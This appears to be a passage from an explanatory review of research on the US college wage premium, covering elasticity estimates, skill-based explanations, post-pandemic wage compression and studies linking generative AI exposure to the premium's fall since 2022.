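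*Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reaches a similar conclusion. Assuming an elasticity of substitution of 5, it finds that graduates' efficiency relative to other workers doubled after 1963 but has been flat since about 2000. The paper defends this high elasticity by showing that a value of 1.5 would require graduates' relative efficiency to have grown 48-fold since 1963. Output would then be about six times its actual level, unless workers without degrees had become 85 per cent less efficient. Neither is plausible, which is a strong argument against combining a low elasticity with the usual explanation of the premium.

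It is less clear that technology stopped favouring graduates. Efficiency in this calculation combines technology with workers' skills, so a relative decline in what graduates learn could have offset further gains from technology. Schools may also have narrowed the gap by teaching everyone to use computers, or newer equipment may be simpler to operate. Slower invention would have a similar effect in Hassan and colleagues' model, because technologies need fewer graduates as they age.

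Bowlus and colleagues found that spending on computers and software fell sharply as a share of GDP after 2000, which fits a slowdown in skill-biased technical change. But the Cleveland Fed paper reports that the stock of equipment kept growing at the same pace as before. If equipment still complemented graduates as strongly as Krusell and colleagues estimated, that growth should have kept raising the premium.

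### Did workers change instead?

Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, explain the premium mainly through workers' skills. In their model, people choose whether to attend college and then divide their working time between producing and training. A wage is the price of skill multiplied by the amount of skill a worker supplies. To separate price from amount, they use census pay data for men from 1940 to 2019 and look at how each generation's pay changes over its career.

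One study finds that the price of college-educated skill relative to other skill has barely moved since 1940, and that the premium changed because the amount of skill per worker changed. Recent generations start work with less human capital and learn more slowly on the job, and the decline is worse among those who did not attend college. In the study's model, men with some college earned 93 per cent more than other men by the end of the period. If new workers had kept the starting skills and learning ability of the 1970 generation, the gap would have been 59 per cent. Without any skill-biased technical change after 1970, it would have been 97 per cent, because in this model skilled workers' higher productivity also raises everyone else's pay.

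The work of Fonseca and colleagues does not explain the plateau, because the gap they study, between men with any college education and all other men, was still rising in 2019. They attribute its later rise to falling skill among men who did not go to college, while the skill of those who did stagnated.

However, Fonseca and colleagues cannot observe skill directly, so they infer learning ability from how fast pay grows with experience. A man without a union contract, whose father's contract guaranteed yearly raises, would appear in the model as a slower learner. The model also includes a shift that affects all workers' productivity equally, which they say may capture changes in labour institutions. When they hold that shift at its 1970 level, the gap at the end of the period is 69 per cent. Some of what they attribute to workers and to general productivity could therefore be the effect of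 institutions.

### Low-wage pay after the pandemic

From 2020, rapid pay growth among low-wage workers put downward pressure on the flat premium. *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, links this growth to a tight labour market. When employers are short of staff, workers such as cashiers become more likely to quit for better pay, so employers who had been able to pay low wages have to raise them. Graduates gain less because many already had other offers. The survey differences described earlier explain why the premium in Bengali and colleagues' weekly data rose slightly over the same years.

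The usual measures of labour institutions do not explain the change. The federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 and unions did not regain members, though higher state minimum wages probably helped in some places. The episode does support the broader idea behind the worker-power account, that pay depends on what workers could get elsewhere as well as on what they produce. It also shows that a labour shortage can give low-paid workers bargaining power without a union.

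Tight labour markets do not fully explain the fall in the premium, because the hourly premium kept falling after 2022 even as vacancies became scarcer relative to job-seekers. Katz lists tight labour markets, inflation, remote work and AI as possible reasons why the supply-and-demand model predicts far too high a premium after the pandemic, but does not estimate how much each contributed. About 40 per cent of college-educated workers work remotely, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of high-school workers. If graduates accept lower pay in exchange for working at home, the premium can fall without reducing the overall advantage of having a degree.

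### The fall since 2022 and generative AI

José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín find that the pay gap between workers with at least a bachelor's degree and all other workers fell by 5.1 log points between 2022 and 2026, the sharpest change since the plateau began. This is a wider comparison than the college premium proper. After inflation, graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 per cent and other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 per cent, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026). Gains among workers without degrees therefore account for about three fifths of the narrowing.

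Using the supply-and-demand model, the three economists conclude that relative demand for graduates fell in every year from 2022 to 2026, the first sustained fall in a series that starts in 1914. Whether demand fell depends on the elasticity of substitution and on how fast supply grew. With Goldin and Katz's elasticity of 1.64, a premium that drops by 5.1 log points in four years implies that demand fell only if supply grew by less than about 2.1 per cent a year. If supply had kept growing at its average since 2000, about 2.4 per cent, demand would still have risen slightly. If the elasticity was high enough or supply grew slowly enough, demand fell. In either case, demand growth slowed sharply.

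The estimate of AI's part uses an index of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. In 2022, graduates' jobs averaged 0.473 on this index and other workers' jobs 0.302. Combining that gap with the slower pay growth in exposed jobs gives the earlier, non-causal estimate that AI accounts for about 28 per cent of the fall in the premium. The College Investor reports a range of 28 to 32 per cent for these estimates, which leaves more than two thirds of the fall unexplained by AI.

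A companion paper by the same economists, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), makes a stronger case that AI lowers pay in exposed occupations. It compares occupations within the same industries, mainly office-based ones such as finance and information. Between the years before ChatGPT and 2025, median pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell by 4.9 per cent relative to those at the 10th percentile. Starting pay fell by 10.8 per cent on the same comparison. The economists detected no change in employment.

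Moves between employers fell by more than a quarter in jobs exposed to AI, and workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. Azar and colleagues conclude that AI has given employers more power to set wages. If so, technology is now weakening graduates' bargaining position, much as the worker-power account describes for workers without degrees.

Critics doubt that AI started the decline. *Marginal Revolution*'s commentary on the abstract rejects AI as the driver, though it gives no reasons. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the premium had already stopped rising before 2022. Two further objections concern the timing and the business cycle:

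- *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) places the start of the trouble before the chatbot's release in November 2022. Job postings in highly exposed occupations had peaked that spring, according to research cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).
- The same review warns that exposed jobs are also sensitive to the wider economy, so a downturn could look like displacement by AI.

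Azar and colleagues answer the second objection by comparing jobs within the same industry and year and controlling for remote work. Pay is still lower in jobs exposed to AI, so a general downturn or a shift to home working is unlikely to explain the difference. This result does not show how much of the national premium AI removed.

The effect may be largest for new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates from the most exposed college majors initially earn 13 per cent less and are five percentage points less likely to have a job. Part of the loss comes from taking work in lower-paying sectors, similar to the move down the occupational ladder that Beaudry and colleagues described a decade earlier.

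### Explanations added after the fact

Supporters of the technology account now attribute the plateau to a change in the kind of technology. They argue that computers took over routine work and helped graduates, while newer tools are easier for everyone to use or can do graduates' own tasks. This is plausible, but most of this explanation was developed after the model had failed to match the data. *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology* objects that economists have repeatedly added breaks to the time trend to make the model fit, with little theoretical basis for where to put them. It also reports statistical tests suggesting that the original fit may have been spurious, since two series that both drift over time can look related when they are not.

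The objection applies fully to Bengali and colleagues' curved trend, which would fit a plateau whatever its cause. It applies less to Beaudry and colleagues. They also wrote after the premium had flattened, but they explained the turning point by arguing that firms had built most of the systems they needed. The objection hardly applies to the evidence from age groups, where the estimated effect of supply barely changed.

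In *Labor Day 2025* (2025), an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist James K. Galbraith argues that economic conditions and politics determine pay structures. He says the technology account could explain the plateau only through an unseen glut of graduates or an unseen slowdown in technology, and that there is little evidence for either. But that account does not need a glut, because the supply of graduates has grown steadily, and job advertisements and spending on computers provide some independent evidence that demand slowed. The essay also does not estimate which political or economic events stopped the premium from rising around 2000.

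Supporters of the institutions and worker-power accounts can reply that inequality moved elsewhere, with owners and a small number of top earners taking the gains. The college premium hardly reflects these gains because it averages log pay from surveys that cap high earnings. Katz also finds that rising top pay among graduates matters more after 2000, so the facts are not in dispute. But this explanation, too, was offered only after the premium had flattened. Profits and top pay were already rising in the 1980s and 1990s, when the premium was rising too, and the account does not explain why weaker bargaining should have widened the gap between graduates and high-school workers until 2000 and then stopped widening it.
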